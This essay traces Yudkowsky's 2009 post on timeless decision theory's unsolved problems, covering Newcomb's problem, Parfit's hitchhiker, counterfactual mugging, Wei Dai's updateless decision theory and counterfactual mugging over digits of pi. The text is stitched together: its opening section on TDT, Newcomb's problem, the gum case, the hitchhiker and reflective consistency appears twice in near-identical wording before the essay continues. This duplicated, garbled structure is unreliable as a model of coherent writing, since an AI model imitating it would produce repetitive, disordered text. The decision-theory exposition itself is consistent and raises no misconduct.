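# Yudkowsky's "Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve" and the path to updateless and functional decision theory

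## How timeless decision theory works and which problems it left open

Decision theory asks how an agent with given beliefs and goals should choose among its options. The main rival theories agree about most everyday choices but disagree when someone has predicted the agent's choice and acted on the prediction. Eliezer Yudkowsky designed timeless decision theory (TDT) for such cases. He was a researcher at the Singularity Institute, an artificial intelligence nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In July 2009 he posted *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve* on the group blog LessWrong, listing problems that TDT could not handle, though he believed it did solve older puzzles.

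### Newcomb's problem, the hitchhiker and the two standard theories

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best known of these puzzles, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to his colleagues in 1969. Omega, an imagined being that predicts choices reliably and is honest about the problems it poses, sets two boxes in front of you, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one. You can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Omega put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that you would take both. Omega has already made its prediction, and nothing you do now can change the contents.

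Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Taking only the opaque box is excellent news, because people who do so find a million dollars in it. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected causal effects. The agent's choice cannot affect what is in the opaque box, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever it contains, so the CDT agent takes both and ends up with $1,000.

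In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) writes the two rules as formulas that differ in one term. An EDT agent scores an act A by summing U(O) × P(O | A) over all outcomes O, where U(O) is the value of O and P(O | A) is the probability of O given the news that A happens. A CDT agent replaces P(O | A) with P(O | do(A)), the probability of O if an outside intervention set the act to A and left unchanged everything that the act does not cause.

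Other cases favour CDT over EDT. Suppose a gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum, while the gum itself protects the throat. In Yudkowsky's version, 89% of carriers who chew gum die, compared with 99% of carriers who don't. Among non-carriers, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing lowers the risk for both groups, but it is also strong evidence of having the gene. An EDT agent therefore compares a death rate near 89% if it chews with one near 11% if it doesn't, and chooses not to chew. This choice has no effect on its genes and makes a fatal abscess more likely.

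CDT and EDT both fail in Parfit's hitchhiker. You are dying of thirst in the desert when a driver who is very good at reading faces offers you a lift to town in exchange for $100 on arrival. You are both selfish. A CDT agent knows that it won't pay once it reaches town, because the ride will be in the past and paying will cause nothing except the loss of $100. It can say "yes" in the desert, but the driver sees that it is lying and leaves. An EDT agent does no better, because in town it already knows it was rescued, so paying would give it no further good news.

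### Reflective consistency

Yudkowsky's test for a decision method is reflective consistency. A method passes if an agent using it, and able to rewrite itself, would see no reason to replace it. CDT fails by its own standard in Newcomb's problem. Before Omega makes its prediction, a CDT agent can work out that it will receive $1,000 if it keeps its present method and $1,000,000 if it rewrites itself to take one box, so it rewrites itself.

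The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper answered this sort of argument in 1978. They said that if a good predictor rewards irrationality, irrational people will get rich, but that is no argument for irrationality. Yudkowsky grants part of the point. He imagines a superintelligence that will kill your daughter unless you choose between two boxes by alphabetical order. Even an agent that maximises expected utility would rewrite itself in this case, and nobody should think less of expected utility for it. So he restricts the test to problems where the payoff depends only on which decision you make, not on how you reach it. Newcomb's problem qualifies, since Omega pays anyone who takes one box, for whatever reason. I think this is a fair reply to the charge of favouritism, though it won't persuade someone who thinks that rationality is about causing good results rather than receiving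 them.

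## How timeless decision theory works and which problems it left open

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is an account of rational choice by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, an artificial intelligence nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Decision theory asks how an agent with given beliefs and goals should choose. The main rival theories agree about most everyday choices but disagree when someone has predicted the agent's choice and acted on the prediction. Yudkowsky designed TDT for such cases. In July 2009 he posted a list of problems that TDT could not handle, *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, on the group blog LessWrong. The list is easier to understand after the older puzzles that he believed TDT did solve.

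### Newcomb's problem, the hitchhiker and the two standard theories

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best known of these puzzles, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to his colleagues in 1969. Omega, an imagined being that predicts choices reliably and is honest about the problems it poses, offers you a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. Omega has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Nothing you do now can change the contents.

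An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome. It takes only the opaque box, because people who do so find a million dollars in it. An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best expected causal effects. Its choice cannot affect what is in the opaque box, and taking both boxes gets it $1,000 more whatever is in there, so it takes both and ends up with $1,000.

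Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, writes the EDT and CDT rules as formulas that differ in one term. An EDT agent scores an act A by summing U(O) × P(O | A) over all outcomes O, where U(O) is the value of O and P(O | A) is the probability of O given the news that A happens. A CDT agent replaces P(O | A) with P(O | do(A)), the probability of O if an outside intervention set the act to A and left unchanged everything the act does not cause.

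Newcomb's problem seems to favour EDT, but other cases favour CDT. Suppose a gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and inclines them to chew gum, while chewing gum protects the throat. In Yudkowsky's version, 89% of carriers who chew gum die, against 99% of carriers who don't; among non-carriers the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing lowers the risk for both groups, but it is also strong evidence of having the gene. An EDT agent therefore compares a risk of death near 89% if it chews with one near 11% if it doesn't, and decides not to chew. This doesn't change its genes, and it makes a fatal abscess more likely.

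CDT and EDT both fail in Parfit's hitchhiker. You are dying of thirst in the desert when a driver who is very good at reading faces offers you a lift to town in exchange for $100 on arrival. Both of you are selfish. A CDT agent knows that it won't pay once it reaches town, because the ride will be in the past and paying will only lose it $100. It can say "yes" in the desert, but the driver sees that this is a lie and leaves. An EDT agent does no better, because in town it already knows it was rescued, and paying is not evidence of any further benefit.

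### Reflective consistency

An agent that expected these situations would want to be a different kind of agent, and Yudkowsky based a test on this. A decision method is reflectively consistent if an agent that uses it, and can rewrite itself, would see no reason to replace it. CDT fails this test by its own standard. Before Omega makes its prediction, a CDT agent can work out that keeping its present method will cause it to receive $1,000 and that rewriting itself to take one box will cause it to receive $1,000,000, so it rewrites itself.

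The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper answered this sort of argument in 1978 by saying that if a good predictor rewards irrationality, irrational people will get rich but still be irrational. Yudkowsky grants part of the point. He imagines a superintelligence that will kill your daughter unless you choose between two boxes by alphabetical order. Even an agent that maximises expected utility would rewrite itself to choose that way, and this doesn't count against maximising expected utility. So he restricts the test to problems where the payoff depends only on which decision you make, not on how you reach it. Newcomb's problem qualifies, since Omega pays anyone who takes one box. This restriction answers the charge that the test favours a particular method of deciding, but it won't persuade someone who thinks rationality means causing good results rather than merely receiving them.

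The rewritten CDT agent still behaves oddly. If it rewrites itself at 7 a.m., it has a causal reason to take one box whenever Omega examines it after 7, but none if Omega examined it at 6:59. Yudkowsky made this point in the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post by LessWrong contributor Wei Dai. Yudkowsky wanted a theory under which the agent takes one box in both cases, without a patch or promise beforehand.

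### A node for the result of a computation

Under TDT, you choose as if setting the output of the computation you run, wherever that computation occurs. Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, posted on 19 August 2009, builds up to this rule from causal graphs, which are diagrams where each node is a variable and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had worked out their mathematics. One standard result is called "screening off". If you have observed everything upstream of two events, and nothing downstream of both, learning about one should not change your expectations about the other.

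Two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, are both set to compute 123 × 456. You have inspected every transistor in both machines, but you haven't done the multiplication. If you learn that the Mars display shows 56,088, you can conclude that the Venus display does too, before light could have crossed between them. Your remaining uncertainties about the two displays are therefore correlated, although the usual reading of the graph implies that they should be independent.

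The 2010 paper quantifies the mistake using the multiplication 678 × 987. Suppose you know only that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you give each a 50% chance. If the two calculators' displays were independent, there would be a 25% chance that both show 669,186 and a 50% chance that they disagree. Nobody who trusted the calculators would bet that way. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the unknown result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each display. This gives the right correlation between the displays, and evidence flows through the node as it would through any hidden cause. For example, if three slightly unreliable calculators did another multiplication, and two showed 56,088 while the third showed 56,086, you would bet on 56,088. The node represents your ignorance of what follows from things you already know. Yudkowsky says he does not believe that a Platonic multiplication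 floats in space and acts on the displays.

The second addition is to treat the agent's own decision in the same way, as the output of a computation that may run in more than one place. To compare options, the agent performs what Pearl called surgery on the graph. It sets the node to some value, ignores whatever would ordinarily have determined that value, and works out what changes downstream. The formula in *Ingredients*, in slightly tidier notation, is:

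**choose the A that maximises Σ U(O) × P(C = A □→ O | R)**

The sum runs over outcomes O. C is the output of the computation that is evaluating the formula, R is the rest of what the agent knows about the universe, and the symbol □→ means "if this were so, that would follow". CDT has a similar formula but applies the surgery to one physical act. Although the TDT formula refers to the computation evaluating it, the agent doesn't need to run itself to find out what it will do, because it assumes each possible output in turn and never has to predict the real one.

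### Newcomb's problem with numbers

The 2010 paper shows how a prediction could share a node with a choice, using the example of Andy, whose mind runs on a computer. At 7 a.m. an experimenter copies Andy, puts the copy through the whole experiment, and places $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if the copy takes that box alone. Andy makes his own choice at 8 a.m. Because he and the copy run the same computation, one node determines both choices, and the contents of the box depend on the copy's choice. If the node is set to "one box", the experimenter fills the box and Andy collects $1,000,000. If it is set to "both", Andy gets only $1,000, so a TDT agent takes one box.

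The answer is the same if the predictor is imperfect. If Omega is right 999 times in 1,000, taking one box is worth 0.999 × $1,000,000 = $999,000. Taking both is worth 0.999 × $1,000 + 0.001 × $1,001,000 = $2,000. A CDT agent instead treats the chance that the box is full as a number p that does not depend on its act.

| Theory | Opaque box only | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
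| EDT | $999,000 | $2,000 |
| TDT | $999,000 | $2,000 |

EDT and TDT agree here but differ in the gum case. No arrow runs from the agent's computation to its genes, so setting the output to "chew" does not change the probability of the gene. If that probability is one half, the chance of death is 48.5% with chewing and 55% without, so the TDT agent chews. In the hitchhiker case, the driver's decision is downstream of the node for the agent's computation. Setting the output to "refuse to pay" therefore saves the $100 but loses the ride, even for a passenger who is already in town. So the TDT agent pays, and the driver, who can tell that it will, stops for it.

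A defender of CDT can object that TDT performs its surgery in the wrong place. If some force unknown to Omega presses the "one box" button for an agent who was going to take both, the box will be empty, just as CDT implies. Yudkowsky replies that a CDT agent who imagines taking one box and finding it empty is imagining one computation with two different outputs, which the agent knows is impossible. He admits that a TDT agent also imagines impossible worlds, since a fixed computation has only one output, but the TDT agent does not yet know which worlds are impossible. This difference is real, but TDT still relies heavily on statements about what would follow if a computation had an output that it does not have. These statements are now known as logical counterfactuals, and TDT has no general method for evaluating them.

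For an Omega that guesses well without running your computation, Yudkowsky drew an arrow from your node to the guess, a fix he called somewhat ad hoc. In *Ingredients*, he wrote that the theory solved 95% of the problems of this kind that he had seen in the literature, but that he could not say in general how to draw the graph when one computation reasons about another without simulating it.

### The July post and its readers

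None of this was available to the first readers of the list of unsolved problems, which LessWrong dates to 20 July 2009. Someone on the Singularity Institute's summer project had asked whether any problem in "Friendly AI", the institute's term for safe and beneficial AI, could be split off for someone else to work on and perhaps write up. Yudkowsky almost always answered no to such questions, and the problems on this list were the one exception he could think of. He wrote that explaining TDT itself would take a long series of posts and was not his priority unless someone let him do a PhD thesis on it. Anyone attempting the open problems could assume that a theory for the direct cases existed.

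Readers objected that Yudkowsky was asking for help with a theory he had not published. One compared him to an Einstein who asks for help with the temperature of black holes before publishing general relativity. Another told him to post the theory already, since if it was correct it couldn't be that complex. Dai's August post opens by saying that there seemed little hope of TDT being published soon, which was part of his reason for building an alternative. The complaints continued after *Ingredients*, when a reader called TDT "vaporware". In the same exchange, Dai made a milder but more damaging criticism, that he understood the idea well enough to get research ideas from it but not well enough to look for flaws. Yudkowsky's answer largely conceded the point. He said that he could write down the formula but had not finished formalising the black box inside it, and that he did not know how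 to make the extended causal graph as rigorous as Pearl's work. The paper appeared in 2010.

### The three open problems

In the first problem on the list, Omega tosses a fair coin after deciding what it will do on each result. On heads, it will ask you for $1,000. On tails, it will give you $1,000,000 if and only if it predicted that you would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads, and Omega asks for the $1,000. Yudkowsky thought that paying was the only reflectively consistent answer, but he had no general theory that produced it, because the agent already knows that it can't get the million. He first credited the puzzle to Gary Drescher's *Good and Real*, then corrected himself. Vladimir Nesov had invented this version, now called counterfactual mugging, and Drescher's was a related one with transparent boxes.

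The second problem came from the economist Robin Hanson, who raised it at a meetup. Ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote, and six of them agree to take a sixth each. Two of the six can do better by offering the four outsiders an eighth each and keeping a quarter apiece. Some other coalition can defeat any winning coalition in this way, and Yudkowsky wanted to know what ideal agents would do.

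The third problem starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A careful player wants to cooperate only if the other player's choice will match their own, whichever option they choose. The other player wants the same thing, so each choice depends on how the other's choice depends on it, and so on without end.

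This last problem arises because, as Yudkowsky noted, TDT works only where the other party's behaviour depends solely on your own choice. This is true by assumption in the cases of Omega and the driver. It can also be true because of symmetry, as when two TDT agents in the same position in a Prisoner's Dilemma can expect to reach the same conclusion and so both cooperate. With many agents and unequal options, there may be no such symmetry. TDT fails the coin problem for a different reason, since Omega's behaviour there does depend on your choice alone.

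A reader of *Ingredients* soon found a problem case for TDT. Omega has some TDT agents play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and lets you enter an agent whose program the others can read. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. Each TDT agent is equally likely to meet another TDT agent or your entry. If you enter a CDT agent, it will defect, but a TDT agent still expects 2.5 from cooperating (half of 5, plus half of 0), compared with 1 if all the TDT agents defect. So the TDT agents cooperate, and your entry gets 6, where a TDT entry would have got 5. Even a TDT agent would therefore send a CDT agent in its place, which seems to be a failure of reflective consistency. Yudkowsky replied that the case lies outside the class of problems he had claimed TDT handles, because the other agents respond to how your entry's choice depends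 on theirs. The defence is legitimate, but it shows that even a simple game can fall outside that class once agents can inspect one another.

The three problems in the July post involve an ordinary coin, bargaining and mutual prediction, and none is about uncertainty over mathematics. Yet TDT included logical uncertainty from the start, meaning uncertainty about facts that follow from what you already know but that you have not computed. The extra node in the calculator graph represents it. In August, Dai asked Yudkowsky why he hadn't said earlier that the theory was mainly about this. Dai's own post treats the handling of such uncertainty as an open problem and uses a "mathematical intuition subroutine" as a placeholder. Yudkowsky's 2010 paper does not specify how to assign the probabilities either, and suggests asking a human mathematician for the moment. Logical uncertainty became a separate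 problem in the weeks after the July post, as contributors began to ask what an agent should do if Omega replaced the coin with an uncomputed fact of arithmetic.

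## Counterfactual mugging and Wei Dai's updateless decision theory

In counterfactual mugging, the first problem on Yudkowsky's July list, Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $1,000. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $1,000,000, provided the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, an agent that will pay if asked has an expected gain of 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, while an agent that will refuse has an expected gain of zero. Once the coin has landed heads, an agent that pays ends up $1,000 worse off than if it had refused.

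A TDT agent makes the second calculation. It weights each outcome by the outcome's probability given everything else the agent knows, and by the time Omega asks for the money, the agent knows that the coin landed heads. Setting its output to "pay" changes what Omega would have predicted, but the prediction affects the payoff only on tails, which now has probability zero. Unlike the driver's decision in the hitchhiker case, the coin flip does not depend on the agent's computation. In *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, Yudkowsky wrote that he wanted to decide "as if" he didn't know how the coin had landed, but had no formal way to make a decision in one state of knowledge depend on the decision he would make in another.

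CDT and EDT agents refuse too, although both would have agreed beforehand. This makes them dynamically inconsistent as LessWrong's wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the term, because given the chance to commit early, they strictly prefer a different choice from the one they will make in the moment. If Omega predicts by scanning the agent and simulating it, a CDT agent will commit to paying before the scan, because its commitment will then affect the simulation. It will not commit after the scan, even if nobody has seen the coin. An EDT agent will commit at any time before it learns the result, provided it takes its own choice as strong evidence of the simulation's. Either agent may also pay after heads if it suspects that it is the simulation, since its answer could then win the real agent the million.

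### Who posed the problem

Nesov posed the problem on LessWrong in March 2009, in *Counterfactual Mugging*. His version has stakes of $100 and $10,000, which give a payer an expected gain of $4,950, and the faces of the coin are the other way round. He ruled out the easy reasons for paying. You hear about the game only after the toss, so you can't sign a contract that fines you for refusing, and you will never meet Omega again. The coin is also deterministic. Even if physics contains many branching worlds, the coin lands the same way in nearly all of them, so you can't justify paying by saying that many other versions of you are collecting the prize.

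Drescher's related case is a variant of Newcomb's problem in which you can see into the large box. Omega, which has a 1% error rate, fills that box only if it predicts that you would take it alone whether it looked full or empty. Drescher argued that you should leave the $1,000 behind even if the large box is empty. He later said in the LessWrong discussion that Nesov's version was simpler, with one simulation instead of two and an Omega that just tells you how the coin landed. Nesov may not have been the first to think of it. A commenter on his post noted that in 2007 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported a similar case by someone named Korff.

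### The agent as a program

Dai published his answer, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, on 13 August 2009. He asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The AI has its own source code, a program S, and an input X, which is a string containing all its memories and sensory data. It must return an output Y. It can't choose Y just by running S, because the question is what S should be.

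Dai then asks what follows if S returns Y on input X. Any program that calls S on X will receive Y and proceed accordingly. The choice also affects programs that never call S but contain something logically tied to it, such as a differently written program that always gives the same output, or one that returns only the first bit of S's output. Dai treats the physical universe as one more program that contains S. An Omega that predicts the agent well is part of that program, and its prediction depends on S's output.

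The agent doesn't know which program its universe is, so Dai gives it a list of candidates and a utility for each way that the whole list might run. The agent estimates how the programs would run using a "mathematical intuition", a component that Dai left undefined. Tyrrell McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the rule more formally. With the notation slightly shortened, it is:

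**on input X, return the Y that maximises Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)**

The sum runs over every combination E of execution histories, one for each program. U(E) is the agent's utility for that combination, and M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run that way if the agent returned Y on input X.

In TDT's formula, the agent's knowledge changes the probabilities of outcomes, whereas in Dai's, the agent uses its input to identify which of its outputs it is choosing, without ruling out any program on the list. If a program never calls S with input X and doesn't depend on that output in any other way, the agent can ignore it, since it will run the same whatever the agent does. But the agent doesn't set that program's probability to zero and rescale the others. Dai's theory is called "updateless decision theory" (UDT) because it omits this step.

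Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging, written as a few lines of Python. The agent starts with $100. In the heads run, it loses $100 if S returns "give $100" on the input "heads". In the tails run, it gains $10,000 if Omega's prediction function returns "give $100" for S on that same input. The agent maximises the average of its two final balances. If Omega predicts perfectly, giving leaves the agent with $0 in the heads run and $10,100 in the tails run, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves it with $100 in both.

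| Output of S on "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

So the agent pays. When the input is "heads", it still gives the tails run a weight of one half, because the weights are part of its goal and the input doesn't change them. Omega doesn't need to be a very good predictor. If it is right with probability q, whichever answer the agent would give, then paying averages 50 + 5,000q dollars and refusing averages 5,100 − 5,000q dollars, so paying is better whenever q is above 50.5%.

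### How ordinary updating reappears

Dai's second example addresses the worry that an agent that never updates cannot learn. Someone draws balls one at a time, without replacement, from an urn containing five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the AI gives a probability that the ball will be red, and it receives a logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. The input to S is the history of draws so far. The AI looks for the outputs that give the best average score over all possible orders of the draws.

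Suppose the first two balls are red. S receives the input "red, red" only in orders that begin with two reds, so its output on that input affects the score only in those orders. Three of the eight remaining balls are red, so the best output is 3/8, the same answer a Bayesian would reach by updating. In Dai's sample run, the predictions begin 0.5, 0.444, 0.375 and fall to zero once all five red balls have been drawn.

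Updating is therefore a safe shortcut when an agent's response to an observation matters only in worlds where it makes that observation. Counterfactual mugging violates this condition because the agent's response to heads determines what it receives on tails.

### Choosing a whole policy

In February 2010 Dai found a case where his own rule failed. Omega copies you and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy chooses A or B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10, and otherwise neither gets anything. Copy 1 has to work out what choosing A would imply about S's output on the input "2". If choosing A implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and both options are worth $0. If choosing A implies that copy 2 chooses B, then both options are worth $10, and copy 1 might as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same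 way and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

Dai had assumed that choosing the best output for each input would add up to the best overall strategy. In the repaired version, UDT 1.1, the agent chooses the strategy directly. A policy f is a complete mapping from possible inputs to outputs, and in McAllister's version the new rule is:

**find the f that maximises Σ M(f, E) × U(E), then return f(X)**

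The agent chooses a policy without using its input. In the copying game there are four policies. Two assign both copies the same letter and earn nothing, while the other two assign different letters and earn $10 for each copy. Because the copies run the same program, they break the tie in the same way and choose the same policy. Each copy then outputs the letter that the policy assigns to it.

Some readers thought the difficulty was trivial, since anyone would match 1 with A and 2 with B. Dai replied that he was asking whether an algorithm could reach that answer by considering logical correlations alone, not whether a person could find it. McAllister argued that a UDT 1.0 agent with a suitable mathematical intuition would win the game. Nesov objected that it is cheating to choose the intuition to fit an answer you already know.

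In the example in LessWrong's wiki entry, an agent sees a coin and chooses between $10 and $20, but it gets nothing if a simulation of it, shown the other face, would choose differently. Matching on $20 is better than matching on $10, so the problem involves more than breaking a tie. A UDT 1.0 agent may take the $10 if it expects its counterpart to do so. A UDT 1.1 agent always takes the $20, because it compares whole policies. Dai's fix is straightforward only when all the agents have the same program and preferences, and he didn't know how to extend it to agents that differ.

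### Yudkowsky's reaction and the red room

Yudkowsky thought he might have to accept Dai's theory. Paying was the reflectively consistent behaviour for an agent that expected such problems, and Dai had found a simple algorithm that produced it. But Yudkowsky wrote that the algorithm, taken at face value, was "a huge bullet to bite even by my standards".

In his example, a coin toss determines how many copies of you there will be. On tails, there will be one copy, in a red room. On heads, there will be one copy in a red room and a googolplex of copies (a 1 followed by a googol of zeros) in green rooms. You wake up in a red room. A UDT agent behaves as if the chance of tails were still 50%, because its output on the input "red" takes effect once in each world and the two worlds started with equal weight. An agent that updated on seeing red would conclude that the coin almost certainly landed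 tails, because on heads it would almost certainly have seen green.

A method for handling one strange bet therefore also changes what an agent should conclude from its own existence. Yudkowsky thought this could be interpreted either as rejecting anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that you are a particular observer, or as accepting the self-indication assumption, which favours possibilities in proportion to how many observers they contain. In this case, the assumption's effect in favour of heads exactly cancels the evidence against heads from the red room. Yudkowsky could not yet say what the algorithm's behaviour meant in terms of beliefs, but six days after Dai's post, he wrote in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of TDT's open problems. He later told Dai, without qualification, that Dai had solved one.

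### Did the July list lead to UDT?

Yudkowsky's list probably contributed less to Dai's theory than the timing suggests. Dai's post came less than four weeks after the list and solved the first problem on it, but he presented his theory as a synthesis of ideas from the forum with a few of his own. When Yudkowsky congratulated him, Dai credited Nesov with solving counterfactual mugging without updating, and claimed credit only for understanding Nesov and making the solution easier to follow. Nesov said that he had been talking about the approach for months and had constructed counterfactual mugging to show where it applied. He didn't think the idea was especially new, since it was ordinary expected-utility maximisation applied to an entire strategy.

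Dai's interest was older and came from other problems. His *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012) begins with Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle in which experimenters wake someone once or twice depending on a coin toss, erase her memory of any earlier waking, and ask her how likely it is that the coin landed heads. The general problem of uncertainty about one's own place in the world comes next, and Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma come last. Counterfactual mugging does not appear. In the comments, Dai traced the first item to a piece he wrote in 1997, when he had no interest in AI but was wondering how people would handle probabilities once minds could be copied. The consequence that startled Yudkowsky was therefore close to Dai's original problem. The July list drew attention to Nesov's puzzle and made it clear that TDT didn't solve it, but there is little sign that it was the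 source of UDT.

### The dispute over whether to pay

UDT tells you to pay, but many people find this absurd because you lose the money and nobody gains anything in the actual world. In the comments on *Counterfactual Mugging*, one reader defended paying by imagining that you have won the toss and Omega tells you that you would have received $10,000 if its simulation of you hadn't refused. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays, which requires paying when you lose. A sceptic answered that this was not his situation, since the coin had already landed and the game would never be repeated. The sceptic has a point, because the argument shows that it was good to be a payer before the toss, but the dispute is about whether that gives you a reason to pay afterwards.

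Another reader replaced Omega with Bob, your neighbour and friend. While you are out, Bob spends $100 on your behalf on one of the last two tickets in a $10,000 lottery, and the ticket loses. Several readers would repay him. But unlike Omega, Bob is a continuing friend, and nothing in the story suggests that he would have withheld a winning ticket from someone unwilling to pay for a losing one.

A later LessWrong discussion produced a better argument, using a symmetrical game. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100 and gives you $10,000 if you would have paid on the other result. An agent that cares only about the actual result refuses and always gets nothing, while one that also cares about the other result always gains $9,900. The commenter who proposed this could not think of a game in which the first kind of agent was certain to do better. You could still pay in the symmetrical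 game and refuse in Nesov's, where a payer who loses the toss gets nothing back, but you would need a principle for caring about unrealised outcomes in one game and not the other.

Another objection is that an agent has no more reason to prepare for Omega than for No-mega, a second predictor who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Yudkowsky replied that an agent that knows about No-mega can take it into account. If you will meet No-mega with probability p and otherwise Omega, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) with Nesov's stakes, and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p. Paying is better as long as p is below about 33%. (A reader who did this calculation got 9/29, or 31%, by treating the payment as a tenth of the prize instead of a hundredth.) In the puzzle, Omega is real and there is no reason to expect No-mega, so the objection doesn't overturn the case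 for paying.

Counterfactual mugging exposes how much UDT depends on the probabilities an agent starts from. One reader asked why anyone should use old probabilities instead of better-informed ones, and pointed out that if the starting point already includes the lost toss, paying only loses money. In the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai considered having an AI do whatever its creator would have wanted when writing it, and ran into a related difficulty. If the creator followed CDT, and Omega had made its prediction before the creator began work, the AI would refuse to pay, because nothing in its code could have caused a different prediction.

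A recent LessWrong post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, treats updateless choice as a way of honoring your past self's commitments. Because it is sometimes worth binding yourself in advance, the author suggests making one general commitment, as soon as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has done this can pay Omega while admitting that the payment is irrational by the usual standards. Dai objected to that concession and wanted to keep looking for an account of rationality on which we should do the rational thing at all times. The author replied that rationality might have two aspects, and that the framing was mainly a way to start a conversation with people who reject the theory.

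This makes paying look less bizarre, and it fits UDT 1.1, in which the agent chooses its policy without using its input. But it offers little to someone who meets Omega before making any such commitment. The author doesn't think it is a complete defence either, and argues in a related series, *Decision theory and metaphysics*, that the full theory needs metaphysical assumptions, which the author believes are true. Nesov's deterministic coin shows the difficulty. If the coin could only have landed as it did, the world in which Omega pays out was never possible. An agent that judges even its general rules by what it now knows will then refuse to pay, because paying requires it to keep giving weight to a world it knows could not have existed.

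## Uncertainty about mathematics and functional decision theory

Dai did not define the "mathematical intuition" with which a UDT agent estimates how the world's programs would run. He compared this gap to EDT's use of prior probabilities whose origin it doesn't explain. The comparison understates the gap, because the mathematical intuition must both assign probabilities to mathematical facts that the agent hasn't worked out and evaluate logical counterfactuals about outputs that the agent's program does not return. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai also assumed, as a placeholder, that maximising expected utility is the right way to deal with mathematical uncertainty.

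### A digit of pi instead of a coin

In September 2009 Nesov posted *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, which replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. If the digit is even, Omega asks you for $100. If it is odd, Omega gives you $10,000, provided you would have paid had it been even. The digit is 8, so Omega asks for the money. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit might give each case a 50% chance, which makes a policy of paying worth $4,950, as with the coin. Nesov wanted to show that it doesn't matter that the coin could have landed the other way while the digit could not have been odd.

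He considered how Omega would decide whether to hand over the prize when the digit is odd. The next digit, the 10,001st, is 5. Suppose your program pays only if the digit is odd. Omega can't find out what you would do with an even digit by running the program unedited, because the program will calculate the digit, find that it is odd and pay. Omega therefore replaces the expression that tests whether the digit is odd with "false" and runs the edited program. That program doesn't pay, so you don't get the $10,000. The edit creates no contradiction because it changes only the program, not pi.

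Omega still has to find the right thing to edit. A coin toss reaches the program as an input, and Omega can supply a different input. If Omega picks the position of the digit at random, the position is also an input, and Omega can replace 10,001 with 10,000. But a program's knowledge of one fixed digit may have no single location, or someone may have obfuscated the code. Nesov answered that the agent's understanding of the question must connect to whatever part of the agent computes the answer, and that Omega can follow this connection.

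A commenter asked what Omega would do if the question were about the number 0 or 1 instead of a digit of pi, and concluded that neither "what would you do if 1 were even?" nor the question about pi has an objective answer, because the result depends on how Omega's program makes the edit. The commenter argued that an agent that knew the details, and stood to gain enough, would rewrite itself to get a favourable result, so no decision method could be reflectively consistent across problems like this. Nesov granted that the edit would be harder for 1, since its evenness affects far more of what an agent knows, but he still expected the idea to generalise. The objection seems stronger than the reply, since Nesov gave no rule for choosing between two possible edits. The question does have a definite answer if Omega simply tells the agent that the digit is even and sees what it does, but an agent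 that can check the digit will then discover that Omega lied.

Dai suggested treating the case as uncertainty about one's own source code. If your test of the digit comes out "even", you may be the original agent, or you may be a copy that Omega edited to get that result. Since you can't tell which, you should act as if you don't know the digit, and pay. On this view, you can keep believing that a mathematical truth could not have been otherwise. The argument works only if Omega runs edited copies.

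### Paying after you know the answer

Vladimir Slepnev, another LessWrong contributor, argued in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* that consistency seems to require paying even when the digit is obvious. Suppose an AI has to write a successor that will face the mugging over the millionth digit of pi. The AI can't calculate the digit, but the successor will be able to, and the successor's winnings go to the AI. The AI must decide whether the successor should pay if asked. Having it pay amounts to a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The AI considers both equally likely, which makes this an excellent bet, so it writes a successor that will pay even after proving that the digit is even.

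If an agent refuses once it has the proof, its earlier self would therefore have wanted to replace it. Slepnev inferred that a reflectively consistent agent apparently needs a "logical prior", a set of probabilities for mathematical statements that it never revises. Such an agent would have to keep caring about worlds where 2 + 2 = 5 after working out that 2 + 2 = 4. He found this startling and asked whether it could be avoided.

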